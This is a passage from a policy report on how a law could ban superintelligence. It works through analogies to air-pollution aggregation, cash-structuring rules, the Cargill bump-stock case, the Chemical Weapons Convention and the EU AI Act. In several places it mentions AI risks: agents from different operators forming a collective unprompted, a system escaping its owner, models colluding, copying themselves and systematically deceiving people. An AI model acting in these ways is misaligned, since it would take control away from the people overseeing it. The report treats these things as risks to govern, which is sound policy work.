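A limit on computing power would have to be extremely low to catch the 10,000 agents in case B, and it might miss case C altogether. Covering all three forms also requires rules about how agents work together, how quickly they work and what they can achieve. Lawmakers have dealt with similar problems in laws on air pollution, cash, guns and chemical weapons. None of those laws mentions AI, so the comparisons below are this report's own analogies, and no court would have to accept them.

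### When do many agents count as one system?

An aggregation rule counts several separate things together toward a single limit. American air-pollution law needs one because a factory can have many chimneys. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit more than a set amount of a pollutant, often 100 tons a year, needs a special permit. If each chimney counted separately, an owner could avoid the permit by building a very large plant out of small units. The permit rules therefore add units together if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on adjoining or adjacent land, and are under the same person's control.

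Summit Petroleum ran about 100 gas wells, scattered over 43 square miles, and a plant that processed their gas. The Environmental Protection Agency treated them all as a single source of pollution because they worked together. In 2012 a federal appeals court disagreed, because the agency's rule required the parts of a source to be "adjacent", which the court took to mean physically close. AI agents can work together from different continents, so a rule for them would have to apply explicitly to agents that work together, wherever they are.

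Control is also a narrow test. In a 2018 letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and the company that processed its gas, the EPA defined control as the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air rules. Under that definition, two businesses could depend on each other completely and still be separate sources.

Cash reporting takes a different approach. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. If a bank knows that several transactions on one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together. A customer who deposits $9,000 on each of three days stays below the daily threshold, so Congress also made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even across several days or banks. In 1994 the Supreme Court required proof that the customer knew splitting was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year.

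Whether a polluter's chimneys count together does not depend on what the polluter knows, but under the cash rules, the bank's knowledge and the customer's intent both matter. An AI law could borrow from both approaches, but it would first need a test for which agents belong together. Four possible tests are whether the agents have the same operator, use the same model, communicate with each other, or share a goal. The table shows how each test applies to cases A and B, the OpenAI agents of July 2026, and an ordinary chatbot service.

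| Test | Case A: a million fast, separate copies | Case B: 10,000 agents, several operators | The July 2026 group | A chatbot with a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common operator | One system if one company runs it | Several smaller systems | One system | One system |
| Shared model | One system | One system only if all the operators use the same model | Almost entirely one system | One system |
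| Communication | Separate systems | One system | One system | Separate systems |
| Shared goal | Separate, except for copies working on the same problem | One system | One system once the agents joined a common project | Separate systems |

A common operator is the easiest of these to prove, because company records show who runs what. But it fails on case B. If seven operators split the agents equally, each runs about 1,400, and a limit of 5,000 agents per operator would affect none of them. Lowering the limit to 1,000 would cover all seven, along with thousands of ordinary businesses.

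An inspector could check whether AI systems share a model by comparing files. But two companies that rent the same model may have nothing else in common, and a rule based on shared models would miss a team built from different companies' models.

A rule based on communication comes closer to capturing what makes a group more than the sum of its members, but communication alone covers too much. The agents on Moltbook exchanged many messages without working together. The rule would have to test whether one agent's work depends on another's results, which is close to how Anthony Aguirre would count computation. The test should also cover indirect contact, since the July group began when an agent left messages where others could read them.

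A shared goal is the hardest to establish. Each July agent started with its own task, and the common projects came later. An inspector would have to find the goal in the agents' records, and a broad enough description of it, such as "advancing medicine", would group together agents that have never had any contact.

A test that requires both communication and a shared goal works better than a test that requires only one. It joins the agents in case B and those in the July group, and leaves the chatbot's conversations separate. It also leaves case A's copies separate, so a drafter who wanted to forbid case A would need to limit total output as well.

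### A group that nobody operates

If one client pays all the operators in case B, a drafter could borrow from the cash rules and add up all the agents working for that client, whoever runs them. The cash rules add up transactions made for the same person, so deposits of one person's money count together even if several couriers make them.

This doesn't help if the agents found each other without any client. No operator controls the whole group, so the pollution rule would count their shares separately. No operator split anything to avoid a limit, so an offence modelled on cash splitting would not apply. Punishing every operator for a group it didn't know about would be harsh, and would make it risky to run even one agent on the open internet.

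One way out is to start each operator's liability when it learns of the group. A draft might read:

- Agents count as one system if they depend on each other's results in pursuing a common task, whoever operates them.
- An operator must withdraw its agents once it knows, or a regulator has told it, that they belong to a system above the ceiling.
- Anyone who divides a system to keep its parts below the ceiling is responsible for the whole.

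Someone still has to detect that the agents are working as a group. Banks can add up deposits because they see the transactions, and companies that rent out models or computing power sometimes have a similar view of their customers' agents. The British bill drafted by ControlAI would require any provider of computing power to report a customer if it knew or suspected a connection with an offence under the Act. The Home Secretary would publish guidance on what should raise suspicion, which could include signs that agents from unrelated customers are working together.

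The bill's stopping powers fit the problem less well. An emergency direction can order a person to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the person has broken no rule. But it can be given only if an AI system "developed or operated by that person" has a dangerous skill. If only the group as a whole has the skill, the Home Secretary might have nobody to direct. Adding the first clause of the draft above to the bill's definitions would help, provided the power also covered anyone operating part of a system.

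A rule of this kind only specifies which agents to measure together, and an inspector can't assemble 10,000 agents from seven companies in a laboratory to find out what they can do. In practice the rule would probably have to rely on a numerical threshold, for example by requiring a licence for any joined group of more than 1,000 agents.

### A limit on speed

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) shows how a rule can fail to limit the speed it was meant to control. In 1934, Congress restricted machine guns, which it defined as weapons that automatically fire more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A semiautomatic rifle fires once each time the shooter pulls the trigger, so it falls outside the definition.

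A bump stock replaces the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The recoil pushes the gun backwards, away from the shooter's finger. The shooter's other hand pushes it forward again, and the trigger bumps into the finger and fires the next shot. According to the dissenting opinion, the effect on the rate of fire is very large:

| Weapon and shooter | Rounds per minute |
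|---|---|
| Semiautomatic rifle, ordinary shooter | about 60 |
| Semiautomatic rifle, professional | up to 180 |
| Semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock | 400 to 800 |
| M16 military rifle, automatic mode | 700 to 950 |

In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to kill 58 people and wound more than 500. The federal firearms agency, which had decided on more than ten occasions that such rifles were not machine guns, then reclassified them as machine guns. The Court overturned the new rule by six votes to three, because the trigger still resets between shots. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, noted that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire but hadn't. The government argued that this reading made the law easy to evade, and the majority replied that a law isn't useless merely because it covers less than its purpose might suggest.

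Justice Alito accepted that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between the two weapons, but said only Congress could change the text. Bills to ban devices that accelerate a rifle's fire had already failed. A regulator who discovers a gap after a disaster may therefore be unable to close it by reinterpreting the law.

An AI law could make the same mistake if it defined a speed superintelligence by its hardware or by the use of a simulated brain. Even a limit on tokens per second would cover a mechanism rather than how fast the system solves problems. If the law allowed 100 tokens per second, ten times the human pace assumed earlier, a model that solved a problem in a tenth as many tokens would finish ten times sooner at the same token rate. Similarly, a bump stock lets a rifle fire at a rate similar to a machine gun's without changing how the trigger works.

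A limit based on finished work would serve the ban's purpose better. It might forbid a system that completes a broad range of professional tasks more than ten times faster than a skilled person, at equal quality. The tasks would have to involve little waiting, because waiting would make a very fast system look slow. They would also have to be varied, so that the rule doesn't cover narrow tools such as pocket calculators, which are already faster than people at arithmetic.

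The chosen limit would have to allow the fast services already on sale. It would also have to apply to the service rather than the model, because speed depends heavily on the provider's machines. The majority in *Cargill* similarly noted that a skilled shooter can bump-fire an unmodified rifle, so its rate of fire depends partly on the shooter.

Limiting each copy's speed does little by itself, because the operator of case A could halve the speed and run twice as many copies. A second limit, on the number of copies multiplied by their speed, would prevent that. The first limit would still be needed, because one extremely fast copy adds little to the total.

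The machine-gun definition is worth copying in one respect, because it also covers weapons that somebody can "readily" restore to automatic fire and parts designed to convert an ordinary weapon into a machine gun. For AI, similar wording could cover a slow system that its operator can speed up by changing a setting, or a harness sold to make separate copies work as a team.

### Naming a quality that nobody has seen

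Drafters can't list abilities that no mind has yet had. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar problem, because chemists keep inventing poisons. It bans all toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them, unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine what inspectors monitor.

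Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon, even though no schedule lists it. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on the schedules at the time, but attacking people with it was still forbidden. Member states added that family of chemicals in 2019.

Most proposed definitions of superintelligence are based instead on what a system can do, whatever its owner wants. A capability clause based on power over the state misses case C if the system does only mathematics. A purpose clause could reach it by making any superhuman ability illegal outside the permitted uses. However, a purpose clause depends on the owner's intentions, and someone who builds a superintelligence to cure cancer has a permitted purpose. Those intentions would not help if the system escaped. A tank of chlorine has no goals, but the main argument for banning superintelligence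 is that it might have some.

Unlike the chemical treaty, ControlAI's draft allows no defence for intentional development on the grounds that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind". That makes sense if the system itself is the danger, but it leaves no way to approve a superhuman system for one safe use.

The treaty's second condition, that types and quantities fit the purpose, may be more useful than its reliance on intention. A pesticide manufacturer has no reason to store tonnes of a nerve agent's ingredients. A system for proving theorems needs a proof checker and a library, but not a bank account, access to other people's computers or the ability to train its successor. A drafter could forbid any system that far exceeds human experts in an important field, unless a regulator has approved a stated purpose and the system's tools, autonomy and hardware match it. An inspector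 could check the tools and hardware without understanding how the system works.

The treaty also forbids chemical weapons whose parts are held "together or separately", and it expressly covers binary weapons, which mix less dangerous ingredients to form the poison. This is a useful precedent for collectives because the treaty covers each ingredient for what it forms when combined with the others.

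### What European law already says about number and speed

The European Union's AI Act does not ban superintelligence, but its criteria for regulating the most capable models already include number and speed. Article 51, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model qualifies if its measured capabilities are high enough, and the Act presumes they are when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

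Those criteria include a model's "level of autonomy and scalability", a phrase also found in Recital 111 of the Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In the annex, the phrase is part of an item on benchmarks and evaluations. Other items cover the number of registered end users and the model's reach, which counts as high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The European Commission says in its published answers that autonomy or access to tools can decide whether a model is designated, and that agents are not a separate category under the Act.

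The Act doesn't define scalability. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), on general-purpose AI, gives "high-volume data processing, rapid inference, or parallelisation" as examples of it. The Code lists these among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with access to computing power that lets a model increase its speed of operations. Elsewhere it lists interactions with other AI systems and a tendency towards "colluding" with them. The Code therefore mentions speed, number and cooperation.

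The Code does not cap any of these factors. Companies that sign it must consider them when they identify risks, but they don't have to keep a model below a given speed or number of copies, and the Code, as CSET notes, is voluntary. It also treats a risk as systemic only if the risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A very large number of copies of a mediocre model would not qualify on this basis, though the Commission might still designate the model for its impact.

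By default, the Code uses "model" to mean all the versions of a model that together create the risk, such as those with different tools or fine-tuning. This stops a developer from assessing only the least risky version. But the Code does not combine models from different companies, so it would still treat each operator in case B separately.

The Code's testing rules may help more with quality. Evaluators must try to draw out a model's full abilities, for example by adjusting the computing power it uses to answer, its rate limits and the software around it. They must at least match the set-ups that users are likely to have. A ceiling on quality would need the same requirement, given how much a change in the software around GPT-6 Astra raised its scores on ARC-AGI-3.

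### Who else the rule would catch

If a chatbot has a billion users and each receives 1,000 tokens a day, about 750 words, the service writes a trillion tokens a day. That is about 11.6 million tokens per second, or the output of roughly 1.2 million copies working at human pace. A limit of a million human-pace copies would forbid this service but allow case B, which would count as only 10,000.

Large organisations raise a different problem. Suppose a company gives each of its 10,000 employees an agent. The agents have one operator, probably run the same model, work towards the company's aims and read documents written by other agents. They pass all four aggregation tests and, on paper, look more like one system than case B does.

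European law mostly avoids this problem by regulating only the strongest models. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that it concerns the providers of the most advanced models in the EU. A ban on collectives can't rely on that, because its targets may consist of ordinary agents. It would need exemptions, and each possible exemption spares a different group:

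| Exemption | Chatbot with a billion users | Company with 10,000 assisted employees | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies serve separate users and share no results | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| People direct the material steps | Exempt | Exempt if employees really direct the work | Not exempt if copies work unattended | Exempt only if people direct the whole project |
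| Fewer than 100,000 human-pace copies | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| A regulator has approved the purpose | Depends on approval | Depends on approval | Depends on approval | Depends on approval |

Human direction separates these cases best. Under ControlAI's bill, a system exercises a skill independently if the people involved play only a "nominal or perfunctory" part, merely supply resources or carry out the system's instructions, or otherwise lack meaningful control. A drafter could reverse this test to exempt agents whose users have meaningful control.

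The exemption would be hard to enforce, however. An employee who approves 500 suggestions a day without reading them looks much the same in a company's records as one who reads each carefully. As agents improve, staff will probably check their work less, and a company could gradually stop qualifying for the exemption without changing its software. Regulators might have to sample decisions and ask employees to explain them.

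A size exemption is easy to apply but leaves case B entirely outside the rule. Approval by purpose is the most flexible option, but the regulator must decide which uses of AI are worthwhile. ControlAI's draft requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk that a person's work will materially improve a dangerous skill. It has no list of exempt systems, but the proportionality requirement should spare a small business that uses a chatbot. Ministers would decide what counts as proportionate.

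### Banning the steps that lead there

Some of the trouble with breadth comes from trying to describe the finished system. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a ban should cover precursors instead. The lawyer who wrote it shares the worry that proof would come too late under a test based on outcomes. Courts can tolerate vague words in murder cases, the lawyer writes, because society survives a wrong verdict.

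The post also warns that companies will look for ways around the rule. The AI Act forbids certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but a company can still build such a system internally, and the usual penalty is a fine. The lawyer compares this with multinationals that legally avoid most of their tax, and concludes that a ban "80% avoided" would be a failure. The post proposes clear thresholds with strict liability, meaning that a company is liable for crossing one whatever it intended. Thresholds could include an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

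The post uses limits from nuclear arms control as models: no test explosions of any size, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These are weaker precedents than they appear. The kilogram figures are used to plan inspections, and many countries lawfully hold more under supervision. The missile figures come from a voluntary export-control arrangement, and the treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force.

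A better precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It covered missiles with ordinary warheads too, partly because inspectors could not easily tell them apart from nuclear ones. The two countries accepted a broader ban to get a rule they could check, and the treaty lasted until 2019.

Together, the precursor rules in ControlAI's draft bill could address all three of Bostrom's forms. The bill measures computing power partly by throughput, and both the speed of AI systems and the number that can run at once depend on throughput. Ministers could add coordination with other agents to the bill's list of skills, provided that improvement in it reasonably suggests a superintelligence is near. The ban on automated AI research targets the most likely route to quality superintelligence.

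A rule that limits precursor capabilities could also hamper defenders, who need the skill of breaking into computers to find their own weaknesses. And if the threshold applies to each system separately, an operator could build a group of systems that each fall just below it. The rule therefore needs a way to assess systems together, just as a ban on the finished system does.

*Cargill* also shows the drawback of the precision the lawyer wants. The 1934 definition was about as exact as a legal test can be, and its exactness let manufacturers sell a device with nearly the same effect. Vague wording can fail too, because courts may resolve doubt in favour of the person challenging the rule. A majority of the appeals court judges in *Cargill* did so because they thought the definition was at least ambiguous.

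The cash rules combine an exact figure, which banks can apply without judgement, with a general offence of deliberately working around it. An AI law could make the same compromise, with numerical limits on output, speed and group size backed by an offence of arranging a system to evade them. That would deal with an operator who splits case A among 20 companies, but a group that forms by itself among unrelated operators would remain legal until somebody noticed it.
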